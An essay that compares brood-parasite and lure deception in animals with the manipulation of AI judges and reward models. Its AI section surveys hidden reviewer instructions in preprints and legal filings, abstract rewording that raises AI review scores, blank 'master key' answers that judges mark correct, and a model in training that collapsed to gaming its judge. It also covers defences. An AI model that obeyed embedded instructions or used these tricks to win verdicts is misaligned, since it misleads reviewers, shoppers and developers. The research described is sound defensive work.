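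Rivers (2010) counts Grim and Honza's work among studies in which a parasite's begging raised feeding above the level for a brood of host young, but Davies reports that a lone cuckoo chick is fed about as much as an average brood. Both can be right if the chick is fed as much as a brood for much of its time in the nest and more near the end. The result also depends on how feeding is measured. In another experiment, great reed warblers that heard a cuckoo chick's calls while away from the nest made more feeding visits but delivered no more food in total.

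Of the cuckoo chick's signals, the red mouth has the least support as a supernormal stimulus. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of some chicks in robin, dunnock and reed warbler nests. The parents gave these chicks no more food than their nestmates. Reed warblers also did not bring more food when the whole brood had reddened mouths. The colour might still matter under other conditions, but these three hosts showed no general preference for redder mouths that a cuckoo could exploit.

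### The same trick on other birds

A call that works because it fits the parents' rule should work less well on parents with a different rule. Common cuckoos adjust their calls only partly to their hosts. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) recorded chicks of four hosts (the reed warbler, great reed warbler, dunnock and meadow pipit) and the cuckoos raised by each. The structure of the notes differed between the host species but not between their cuckoos, so the cuckoos were not copying the notes of the chicks they replaced. The cuckoos' call rates did differ between hosts. Madden and Davies (2006) later found that one such difference develops through experience in the nest and leads the hosts to feed the cuckoo more.

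Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, is more flexible. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment in which researchers moved newly hatched chicks from the nests of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren, to those of the buff-rumped thornbill. The chicks began with fairy-wren-like calls and changed them until they closely resembled a young thornbill's. They appear to do this by trial and error, producing varied notes at first and then keeping those that bring food. Feeding visits act as rough scores that guide the chick's calls, much as a reward model's scores guided the search for gibberish.

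This flexibility has limits in other cuckoos. In *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026), cuckoos raised by their main host, the brown babbler, sounded like its young. Those raised by a secondary host, the blackcap babbler, mostly did not, although one closely matched one type of call. The young cuckoos may have been unable to imitate the second host, or the second host may not care what they sound like.

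The chick of another parasitic species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, makes up for having only one mouth without calling faster. It has patches of bare skin on its wings that match the colour of its mouth, and it moves them when a foster parent arrives with food. The host sometimes tries to feed the patch. Experiments show that the patches increase feeding, and the hawk-cuckoo may have evolved them because loud begging attracts predators. Like the common cuckoo's extra calls, these false mouths raise the total that the parents respond to.

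The shiny cowbird, a South American brood parasite that uses many hosts, provides the clearest test of whether a call must sound like the host's. Its chick gives a trembling call of repeated syllables, while young house wrens, a common host, give simple chips. In *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird*, Gloag and Kacelnik (2013) played both calls at wren nests without parasites, matching the recordings for loudness and number of calls. The wrens brought more food in response to the cowbird's calls than to those of their own species. Further tests indicated that this was because each syllable raised feeding as much as one complete wren call, so a single cowbird call acted like a rapid series of wren calls.

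Gloag and Kacelnik then repeated the experiment with great tits, a species with no history of brood parasitism, and the tits responded much as the wrens had. The cowbird therefore exploits a rule that many birds seem to share, to feed more when calls come faster, and its chicks don't need to resemble those of any one host. This helps a parasite with many hosts, because one call can work on all of them, although not all birds follow the rule.

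The brown-headed cowbird of North America does less well with Bell's vireo, a small host that it parasitises heavily. Rivers, Blundell and Rothstein (2014), in *Mismatched begging displays between foreign and host offspring reduce brood parasite fitness*, placed one cowbird in each of 13 vireo nests in Kansas, and one red-winged blackbird, a relative of the cowbird that raises its own young, in each of another 10. For comparison, they filmed 14 nests with one to four vireo chicks. The blackbirds begged at least as intensely as the cowbirds, contrary to the simple prediction that parasites always beg harder. The vireos fed both at about the same rate, but gave each significantly less food than a normal brood of four vireos received.

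The foreign chicks called, on average, at least as fast as four vireos, so they were not calling too little. For vireo broods, call rate accounted for 64% of the variation in feeding and gape area for 78%. For the foreign chicks, the figures were 1% and 4%. Rivers and colleagues suggest that the vireos may be tuned to the structure of their own chicks' calls, or that the calls could not make up for the weak visual signal of a single mouth. The foreign chicks also had red mouths with white edges, while young vireos have orange mouths with yellow edges.

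Those percentages differ partly because of the study's design. The vireo nests held one to four chicks, so calls, mouths and food all increased together, whereas every foreign nest held one chick. Even so, the poor feeding reduced the chicks' weight. Cowbirds in vireo nests were 19% lighter than cowbirds that shared a nest with two young dickcissels, a larger host, and the blackbirds were 28% lighter than those in blackbird nests. None of the 13 cowbirds starved, but at least two of the blackbirds apparently did. A parasite chick can therefore survive to leave the nest even if its display is far from perfect.

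The finding that barn swallows fed their young less when they heard cuckoo calls is harder to interpret. Tian and colleagues played the recordings beside broods of real swallow chicks, so the parents heard a cuckoo but saw their own young. The cuckoo recordings were also a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings. Some were of cuckoos raised by reed warblers, and the rest were of a single cuckoo chick from a swallow nest, which the researchers had recorded with a phone. Males fed less in response to both kinds of cuckoo call, but females did so only for the cuckoos raised by reed warblers. Tian and colleagues also cite an experiment on red-winged blackbirds, which have no history with common cuckoos, in which cuckoo calls increased feeding more than cowbird calls did, so unfamiliarity with the cuckoo does not predict which way a bird will respond.

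### Lures that imitate mates

A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo loses one breeding attempt, whereas some predators exploit an adult animal's search for a mate and kill it. Bolas spiders of the genus *Mastophora* attract male moths by giving off chemicals found in the scent that female moths use to attract mates. Instead of building an ordinary web, the adult female spider hangs from a thread at night, holding a second thread with a sticky droplet at the end, and swings the droplet at moths that come close.

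Each moth species has its own scent blend, so a spider that perfectly imitated the female of one species would miss the males of others. Haynes, Gemeno and colleagues (2002), in *Aggressive chemical mimicry of moth pheromones by a bolas spider*, studied a bolas spider that lives mostly on two moth species with very different scents, one flying early in the night and the other late. The early moth's scent puts off males of the later species, and the spider gives off less of that scent as the night goes on.

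Most scent trails presumably lead to real females, and a quick response helps a male reach a female before his rivals. A spider catches only a few moths in a night, so a male that stopped to check every trail could easily lose more matings to delay than he gained by avoiding capture. A captured moth cannot learn from the mistake, so any defence has to come from inherited differences between males. Because the spider is rare, these differences have little time to spread.

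In many North American fireflies, the male flashes in flight and a female on the ground answers after a delay typical of her species. A female of the genus *Photuris* can answer males of several other species with roughly the right delay for each, then seize and eat those that come to her. Lloyd (1975), in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris Fireflies*, reported that the females seldom answered more than ten males without catching one. The lure works, but most males that get a false answer survive.

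Besides a meal, the *Photuris* female gets chemicals from her prey that protect her against spiders, as Eisner and colleagues (1997) showed in *Firefly "femmes fatales" acquire defensive steroids (lucibufagins) from their firefly prey*. The male still has strong reasons to respond to her flashes, since his adult life is short and a reply usually comes from a potential mate. Males often land at a distance and approach slowly while continuing to exchange flashes, which gives them time to notice a wrong response. Such caution could have evolved without any individual learning it, and a male that the female catches cannot learn from the mistake.

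Sexually deceptive orchids leave their victims alive, so learning can matter in this case. The early spider orchid, *Ophrys sphegodes*, offers no nectar, but male mining bees try to mate with its flowers and carry pollen from one to the next. Schiestl, Ayasse and colleagues found in *Orchid pollination by sexual swindle* (1999) that the flowers produce many of the same waxy compounds as the female bee, in similar proportions. Scenting a dummy with a synthetic mixture of these compounds was enough to make males try to mate with it.

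As with eggs, a perfect copy may not be the best lure. Vereecken and Schiestl (2008), in *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, found that male bees responded more strongly to the scent of another orchid of this genus than to the slightly different scent of local females. They attribute this to a preference for novelty, which may help males avoid mating with close relatives. This resembles peak shift, except that no negative example shifts the response in one direction.

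In *How an orchid harms its pollinator* (2002), Wong and Schiestl found that male wasps learned to avoid places where they had met deceptive orchids, but did not learn to tell orchids from female wasps. This harmed the females in those places, because the males ignored them too.

Wary pollinators are probably one reason why such orchids produce few seeds. Tremblay, Ackerman and colleagues (2005) reported in *Variation in sexual reproduction in orchids and its evolutionary consequences* that about 21% of flowers set fruit in orchids that offer no reward, compared with 37% in those that do. Many of the orchids without rewards imitate food instead of mates, so the gap is only a rough guide to how often a sexual lure fails. A male fooled by a flower loses some time, and in a few species some sperm, but he would lose much more by ignoring real females.

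### A thief that changes its alarm

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, fools the same animals repeatedly. In the Kalahari it follows foraging pied babblers and meerkats and gives alarm calls when it sees a predator. These true alarms let the other animals spend more time feeding. But when one of them finds a large insect, the drongo may give an alarm with no predator in sight. The victim drops the food and runs for cover, and the drongo takes the insect. Such theft can supply up to about 23% of a drongo's food.

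The babbler's problem is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that fleeing from a false alarm costs one unit, the value of the lost insect, and that ignoring a real hawk costs 1,000. If $p$ is the probability that an alarm is true, fleeing pays whenever

$$1000\,p > 1$$

On these invented figures, a babbler should flee even if only one alarm in 500 is true. This rule is sensible even though the babbler will lose many meals by following it. It would do better if it could tell which alarms were false.

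Babblers can learn this to some extent. In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) played them alarm calls in sets of three. The babblers' response weakened when all three calls were the same, but recovered when the third was of a different type. The researchers also recorded 51 different alarms among wild drongos, including imitations of many other species, and found that a drongo returning to the same victim often changed its call after a failure. Because babblers learn to discount a particular call, a drongo can get around that learning by switching to another.

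## Texts written to please reward models and AI judges

Unlike the babblers, an AI judge with fixed parameters doesn't learn from one submission to the next, so a text that fools it will usually keep fooling it until developers change the judge. An attacker doesn't need access to the judge's training and only has to control a text that the judge will read, as anyone does who submits a paper, advertises a product or enters a contest.

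### Who gains from a good verdict

Scientists have a motive to write for AI judges, because AI now does a good deal of the reviewing. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The detection company Pangram classed 21% of them as written entirely by AI and only 43% as written entirely by people. Such detection is imperfect, but the AI share would be large even if the estimate were somewhat off. Other venues use AI openly. At Agents4Science, a conference for AI-generated research, three language models review every paper, and human experts then look only at those that score above 4.0.

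Sellers have a similar motive when an AI assistant recommends products. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) describes a set-up in which a language model ranks the products returned by a search. Each product has a brand, a price and a short description written by its seller. Entrants in automatically graded contests can also write text to please the grader. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 demonstration in which models that produced only nonsensical strings scored highly on several benchmarks graded by AI judges.

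Lin (2025) notes in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that job applicants have put white text in their résumés to influence screening software. Koebler (2026) reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that a legal filing discovered in August 2026 contained a hidden request for any AI reading it to take the filer's side.

The résumés and the legal filing relied on embedded instructions, which can work because the judge may treat a sentence in the submitted text as one of its own instructions. An attacker can also leave instructions out and exaggerate a cue that the judge overvalues, such as a confident tone. This can work even on a judge that never obeys instructions in submitted text.

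Only the overvalued cue closely resembles a begging call. The cuckoo chick's rapid calling raises a quantity that warblers already use to decide how much to feed. An embedded instruction is meant to replace the judge's scoring rule with another, but a chick cannot give its foster parents instructions or replace their feeding rule.

### Instructions that only the AI reads

In July 2025 reporters for Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Lin searched the same preprint server and found 18. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions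 were identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

Lin found none on four other preprint servers and none in published papers, but warned that 18 was a lower bound because authors could insert an instruction for the review and delete it before anyone else saw the paper. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a case that fits this suspicion. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found an instruction in a preprint's figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The journal version of the paper did not have it. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed it had retracted a biomechanics paper that still contained instructions of this kind.

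Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. But all 18 instructions helped the author. Lin points out that a real trap would ask for something that only exposes the reviewer, such as a review of a different paper.

It is less clear how well they worked. Lin cites a 2024 experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own tests hidden instructions changed nothing when the reviewer had explicitly asked the model for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one of the simple instructions found in real preprints. The model mentioned weaknesses despite being told not to, and it would have rated the paper highly even without the instruction. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) finds that an instruction raises scores more reliably when the attacker keeps revising it against a stand-in reviewer than when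 it is fixed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable while others are much more resistant.

The best evidence that hidden instructions work outside the laboratory comes from a conference that used them to catch reviewers. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in every submitted paper telling chatbots to include telltale phrases in their reviews. *IntraGuard* (2026) reports that the conference rejected the submissions of 398 reviewers who had broken its rules. The rejections covered just under 500 papers, about 2% of all submissions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Chatbots had therefore followed the hidden instructions in hundreds of reviews. A model may add a harmless phrase more readily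 than it changes a verdict, so hidden requests for praise might not have worked as often.

The organisers of NeurIPS, another large conference, then did the same. One of their reviewers at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction.

Hidden instructions are easier to detect than cues because the author has to conceal them, and software can look for the concealment. The instructions are no use to a human reader and would embarrass the author if seen. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a file with the text that character recognition finds in an image of the page. Anything that appears only in the file is suspect. This comparison can't detect a cue such as a well-chosen adjective, which appears in both.

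### Rewording that raises the score

According to *When AI reviews science* (2026), AI referees give too much weight to confident language, jargon and the claims in a paper's conclusion. It treats these weaknesses separately from invisible instructions. Al Masoud and colleagues report that a cheerful emoji can make a judge more likely to class a text as harmless.

Li and colleagues measured how much an author could gain from wording alone. They write $f(x)$ for the AI reviewer's score of a paper $x$ and $V(x)$ for the merit that expert reviewers would see in it. The author looks for a new version $x'$ that solves

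$$\max_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |V(x') - V(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small enough to count as ordinary disagreement between reviewers. If $f$ tracked merit perfectly, the author could gain no more than $\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues did not ask experts to measure $V$. They changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper, and assumed that this left the paper's merit alone.

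In each of five rounds, a language model wrote four new versions of a paper's abstract, an AI reviewer scored each version several times, and the best became the starting point for the next round. Under one strategy, the model kept the abstract's meaning exactly; under another, it wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper; under a third, it exaggerated the paper's claims. The main test used 80 papers that conferences had rejected, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Mini as reviewers. An attack counted as a success if the average score from eight reviews rose by a statistically significant amount.

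With the best of the three strategies, the attack succeeded for about 38% of papers. Successful attacks raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. Three attempts per paper at a 5% significance test could produce up to about 14% successes by chance, so chance may explain some of the 38%, but not most of it. For papers that the AI had clearly rejected, the success rate was above 50%. The whole process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

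Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, although no experiment in the paper had changed. The freshly written abstracts, which worked best, were also slightly less predictable to a language model than the originals, which suggests that the new abstracts were not simply clearer. Abstracts tuned to one model often worked on another, though less often than on the first, so an author need not know which model will review the paper.

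Li and colleagues also tried the fresh-abstract strategy on 20 papers that *Nature Communications* had published. It succeeded for four of them (20%) with Gemini and one (5%) with GPT. The GPT result is what chance would produce. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract makes up a smaller part of what the AI reads.

An author can also raise AI review scores without the search. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls its method paper laundering. The author asks a language model to rewrite the paper once, with no hidden instructions or reviewer feedback, and the scores go up. This breaks no current conference policy, because authors may openly say that they used AI to improve their writing. An author may therefore exploit an AI reviewer without intending to.

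Tests of AI shopping assistants also separate cues from instructions. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), an attacking model adds up to 60 words to one product's description, receives the product's new rank, and tries again. The added words must read like ordinary product copy and can't include messages to the AI or requests for a high rank, so any improvement has to come from cues. *E-GEO* (2025) has a model rewrite whole descriptions without changing the facts, for example by using rarer words.

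Honest sellers also write to persuade, so it is hard to say where manipulation begins. *SCI-Defense* (2026) uses the structure of the text to decide. Its detector treats a single, plainly stated safety certificate as information, but a series of endorsements and popularity claims as manipulation of the ranking model. Sellers have long written that kind of copy for human shoppers, though, and those who use it now may be trying to persuade only people.

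### Near-empty answers that judges mark as correct

Judging a response should be easiest when the AI judge is given the correct answer. Developers use such judges to train models on questions whose answers can take too many forms for a simple program to check. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the response matches the reference. The model gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

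Zhao and colleagues were running this kind of training when it collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its behaviour quickly diverged from its starting point. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only the sort of phrase that opens a worked solution, which the judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct. The flaw was exposed through training, but an outsider who knew about it could exploit it without training a model.

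The researchers then tested ten near-empty responses, which they call master keys. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the other six were stock openings or headings in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Existing judges were given these as answers to questions from five collections, three on mathematics (from primary-school arithmetic to competition problems) and two on general subjects. None of the responses answers a question, so every time a judge marks one correct, it is a false positive.

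| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any response and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
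| Master-RM 32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Llama 3 70B accepted a blank space as the answer to 95.1% of competition mathematics problems. Judges made for this task, such as General-Verifier, did better on average but could still fail badly. A judge's strictness could also vary between collections. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1% of the near-empty responses in one general collection and 28% on the competition problems, while GPT-4o accepted 3.6% on the competition problems and 21.5% on primary-school arithmetic.

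A stock opening might count as an overvalued cue, since real solutions often begin that way, but a blank space is harder to see as a cue for anything. Perhaps a capable judge that sees the question works out the answer itself and then compares its own work with the reference. Two results suggest this. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on primary-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. Within the Qwen family, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters also resisted the attack better than those of 32 and 72 billion. If this explanation is right, the master keys are a different kind of failure from a begging call, because the response has little influence on the verdict. But it can't be the full explanation, since removing the question lowered the rate on one of the general collections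 only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably help. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

To repair this weakness, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 existing training examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They then had GPT-4o mini solve 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. These sentences usually describe what the solver is about to do. Training on all 180,000 examples produced two judges, both called Master-RM. None of the ten master keys was among the added sentences, so memorising the test does not explain the low rates in the table.

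The new judges became good at rejecting bad answers and still graded ordinary ones accurately. On 500 ordinary answers that the researchers graded by hand, the smaller Master-RM matched the human grades as closely as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.90 for both. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) On VerifyBench, a public test of such judges, the two Master-RMs were right 94.5% and 95.2% of the time, compared with 95.7% for o1, the best judge tested.

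The truncated answers account for less of the improvement than the repair's name suggests. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original 160,000 examples without the truncated answers, already had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. The Qwen model without that training had a rate of 12.6%, though part of this difference may come from the models' different prompts. Adding the truncated answers lowered the average from 1.1% to 0.1%. They helped most in the worst cases, lowering the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

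The problem persists in a newer system. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) pairs a language-model judge with a fixed program that checks answers. The pair still accepted 11.5% of responses that reasoned about a question but never gave a final answer, compared with 15.1% for the judge alone. Some of those responses mentioned the right answer in their reasoning, so they are a harder test than a blank space.

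### Rewordings that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from ETH Zürich, tested reward models rather than the yes-or-no judges that master keys fool. It took pairs of answers in which the model scored the better one higher, then tried to reverse the order without changing the meaning of either answer.

To find a rewording, they calculated which five tokens in each answer affected the scores most and had GPT-4o rephrase the text at those points. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the preference flipped. In a separate attack, they kept the original wording and added a vague warning after the better answer and a vague endorsement after the worse one. They tried up to five such pairs, stopping if one worked.

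The study covered four reward models. One, Poisoned-Reward-7B, came from an earlier experiment that deliberately corrupted its training data, but the attacks here did not use that corruption. The table gives results for 2,312 comparisons about harmlessness. "Recovered" is the share of reversed pairs in the held-out test set that the researchers' learned correction put back in the right order.

| Reward model | Reversed by rewording | Of these, recovered | Reversed by added sentences | Of these, recovered |
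|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 41.0% | 20.5% | 36.0% | 81.3% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 4B) | 37.8% | 33.3% | 33.1% | 95.2% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 65.3% | 76.0% | 100.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 30.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 92.0% |

On a second set of comparisons, between true and false answers to factual questions, rewording reversed between 28% and 64% of correct preferences, and added sentences reversed between 24% and 99%. The highest figures are less alarming than they look because Beaver-7B, which had the 99%, had preferred the true answer in only 14% of pairs before the attack, far below chance. The attack could reverse only those few correct preferences, which may have been close calls.

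An outsider would also find these attacks hard to copy. The researchers altered both answers, but a job applicant, for example, can't add a warning to a rival's letter. Their rewording method requires access to the reward model's weights. It is also debatable whether the added sentences preserve the meaning, since a person told that an answer might be harmful could reasonably think less of it. The rewordings are better evidence that the reward model overvalues a cue, although the study relied on instructions to GPT-4o, rather than on human readers, to keep the meaning the same.

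To detect the attacks, the researchers examined the reward models' internal states, which are long lists of numbers in which many concepts overlap. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert each list into a longer one of 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether someone had tampered with a pair of answers, using the difference between the two answers' features.

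On the harmlessness comparisons, this classifier identified reworded pairs with 92% to 95% accuracy, while a classifier that used the original internal state reached only 51% to 56%, hardly better than guessing. The advantage shrank when the attack changed. For the Llama-based Skywork model, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Anthropic's Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, and from 93.9% to 83.1% when the added sentences were of a new type.

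The learned correction used the same features to adjust each answer's score. It undid most of the damage from added sentences but much less from rewording. After rewording, it recovered more than half of the harmlessness preferences for only one of the four models. With Claude's rewordings, it recovered 17.8%. Another repair suppressed the 200 features that attacks raised most. It recovered somewhat more of the reworded pairs for three of the models, but it cut the Qwen-based Skywork model's accuracy on a general test of reward models from 83.0% to 59.6%.

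A control experiment on Poisoned-Reward-7B helps explain why rewording is so hard to undo. Suppressing the 200 chosen features recovered 35.4% of the reworded pairs, and suppressing 200 random features recovered 34.8%. An added sentence has a concentrated effect, which the researchers could trace to the words responsible. Rewording spreads its effect over many small word choices, most of which also carry part of the answer's meaning. A developer who can detect a reworded pair but not correct it could still send it to a person.

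## When the exploiter shapes what the victim learns

The rewordings in the Zürich experiments changed the text that the reward models scored but not the models themselves. Misimprinting, in which a host learns to recognize a cuckoo's egg as one of its own, changes the learner.

### How a warbler gets to know its own eggs

Much of the evidence that cuckoo hosts learn their eggs comes from great reed warblers on the Chikuma River in central Japan. *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age* (Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, 1992) reports on 65 nests there that held a real cuckoo egg. Cuckoos had laid 51 of these eggs in the nests, and the researchers had added the other 14. The warblers rejected 39 and accepted 26, and age seemed to explain much of the difference. Yearling females often keep some ragged juvenile tail feathers, and 13 of the 19 females with such feathers accepted the egg,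 compared with 9 of the 30 without them.

The rejection rate was 87% early in the season, 30% in mid-season and 100% in the last few nests. This pattern also fits an effect of experience, because older females start first, yearlings start later, and the latest nests mostly belong to birds that have already nested once that year.

In *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995) tested whether some warblers were unable to reject eggs, using eggs that looked increasingly unlike the warblers' own. The birds rejected about 62% of real cuckoo eggs, 79% of warbler eggs painted light brown and 94% of those painted dark brown. Nearly every bird could therefore reject an egg that looked different enough from its own, but some tolerated a wider range than others.

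Older birds may differ from yearlings in more than experience, so the researchers also changed what the birds saw. At some nests they replaced each egg with a dark brown one soon after the female laid it, until she had four brown eggs and none of her own. At others they let her lay normally and replaced a single egg with a brown one on the fifth morning. Early-season breeders, most of them experienced, nearly always rejected the brown eggs under both treatments. Mid-season breeders rejected the single brown egg in 12 of 13 nests, but the full brown clutch in only 10 of 17.

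Twelve females incubated the brown clutch for three days, and the researchers then gave each one back one of her own eggs. Three of the four early breeders threw out all the brown eggs within 36 hours. Only one of the eight mid-season breeders did so, and she took more than three days. Lotem and colleagues suggest that the older females recognised the returned egg because they remembered their eggs from the year before.

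In a second experiment, 22 mid-season females incubated their own eggs for six days before the researchers removed the clutch. When these females nested again, 20 rejected a light brown egg, compared with 22 of 32 females that faced one in their first nest of the season. The higher rejection rate could have come from a few more weeks of maturing, but maturing would not explain the result with the brown clutches, because the mid-season females in both of those groups were at the same stage.

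One prediction of the learning hypothesis failed. If a novice learns whatever lies in her first nest, the young females that had incubated only brown eggs should have rejected their own egg when it was returned, but none did. They had all seen their own eggs briefly, since the researchers could remove an egg only after it was laid, and they may have learned them in that time. Alternatively, warblers may have an inborn preference for learning eggs like their own. The brown eggs apparently widened the range of eggs these birds accepted without excluding their own.

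Other hosts fit the pattern less well. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, notes that first-year breeders of many species already reject foreign eggs, and that studies have typically found no effect of a female's age. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, put eggs into finished but empty nests in north-eastern China. The nests belonged to Oriental reed warblers, the same kind as the Japanese birds, which many ornithologists now treat as a separate species from the European great reed warbler. The owners rejected all 12 plain budgerigar eggs and 10 of 12 with painted spots, but accepted all 10 eggs from other warblers.

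These birds had no egg of their own in the nest to compare, so they must have used a standard they already had. Yan and colleagues did not know which birds were breeding for the first time, so they could not tell whether that standard was inborn or learned in earlier years. The Japanese and Chinese results would both make sense if warblers inherit a rough idea of what their eggs look like and refine it with experience, but no one has shown this directly.

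### The cost of learning too quickly

A novice that memorised her first egg and rejected anything different would be hard for a cuckoo to fool, but she might also throw out her own eggs. In the 1995 study, observers rated how much the eggs in each clutch differed in shade on a scale from 1 to 5, and 19% of clutches scored above 3. Young females were more likely to lay these uneven clutches. Some warblers had also rejected painted eggs that stood out no more than the odd egg in another female's natural clutch, so a bird this strict would risk rejecting her own eggs if she had not yet learned how much they vary.

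Lotem and colleagues worked out how common such mistakes must be before a host does better to accept every egg. Let $p$ be the fraction of nests that cuckoos parasitise, $X$ the number of eggs in a normal clutch, and $e$ the chance that a host that tries to reject picks the wrong egg. Accepting everything is better when

$$e > \frac{p(X-1)}{1+p(X-2)}$$

If a clutch has four eggs and cuckoos use 20% of nests, a host should attempt rejection unless she would be wrong more than 43% of the time. If cuckoos use only 5% of nests, that threshold falls to 14%. A novice host in a place with few cuckoos may therefore do best to see her whole clutch, or even several clutches, before rejecting anything. But if a cuckoo lays in her nest during that time, she can learn to recognize its egg as one of her own.

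Davies describes the damage as permanent, which is less certain. In the Japanese experiments, 12 females that had accepted a painted egg received another in their next nest, and 9 accepted that one too. Misimprinting would explain this result, but so would the simpler possibility that these birds were more tolerant from the start.

The experiment by Moskát and colleagues in Hungary gives a better comparison. Great reed warblers that had a foreign egg in the nest before they began laying rejected a second one in 18 of 34 nests (53%). Those that received one only late in laying rejected it in 13 of 24 (54%). Early exposure therefore had no overall effect, but only eight of the birds were known first-time breeders, the group in which misimprinting should matter most.

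In 2009, Bill Strausberger and Stephen Rothstein proposed that cowbirds may overcome egg rejection by causing hosts to misimprint on cowbird eggs. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which hosts that found a parasite-like egg at the start of their clutch later accepted more foreign eggs, though they also cite a result that points the other way. Even if misimprinting happens, cowbirds may not have evolved to cause it. The cowbird that lays the first egg benefits from the host's mistake only if she or a close relative returns to the same host. Otherwise, the benefit goes to any cowbird that later lays in that host's nest.

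A parasite also can't easily make its egg the first one a host sees. In Japan, the warblers rejected seven of the eight cuckoo eggs that appeared before the host had started laying. Most cuckoos laid during the host's laying period, when their eggs were less conspicuous but usually sat beside at least one of the host's.

### Why it may be better not to learn chicks

Reed warblers that are fussy about eggs will still feed any chick. Davies describes an explanation that Lotem proposed in 1993. A novice that finds a cuckoo egg in her nest also sees her own eggs, but a cuckoo chick soon throws everything else out of the nest. If she learned to recognise chicks the way she learns to recognise eggs, and her first brood had a cuckoo in it, she would learn only what the cuckoo looks like and reject her own young in later years.

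A simplified version of Lotem's argument, which doesn't use his equations, shows how bad it is for the host to learn this way. Suppose that cuckoos take over a fraction $p$ of broods, that a brood of the host's own young is worth $V$, that rejecting a cuckoo chick saves the host $b$, and that the host has $n$ more broods after her first. A host that doesn't learn accepts any chick.

With probability $1-p$ the first brood is her own and she learns correctly. She can then reject a cuckoo chick in about $np$ later broods. With probability $p$ she learns the cuckoo, and loses her own young in about $n(1-p)$ later broods. The expected gain and loss are

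$$\text{gain} = (1-p)\,n\,p\,b \qquad \text{loss} = p\,n\,(1-p)\,V$$

Everything except $b$ and $V$ cancels, so learning benefits the host only if $b$ is greater than $V$. By the time she could reject the cuckoo chick, her own eggs or young are usually gone. Rejection saves her some weeks of work and perhaps leaves time for another nest. This benefit, $b$, is unlikely to exceed $V$, the value of a whole brood. With $p = 0.2$, $n = 4$, $V = 3$ and $b = 1$, she gains 0.64 from learning and loses 1.92.

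Whether cuckoos are common or rare makes no difference in this version. When they are rare, few novice hosts learn to recognize a cuckoo chick as their own, but those that learn correctly seldom have a cuckoo to reject.

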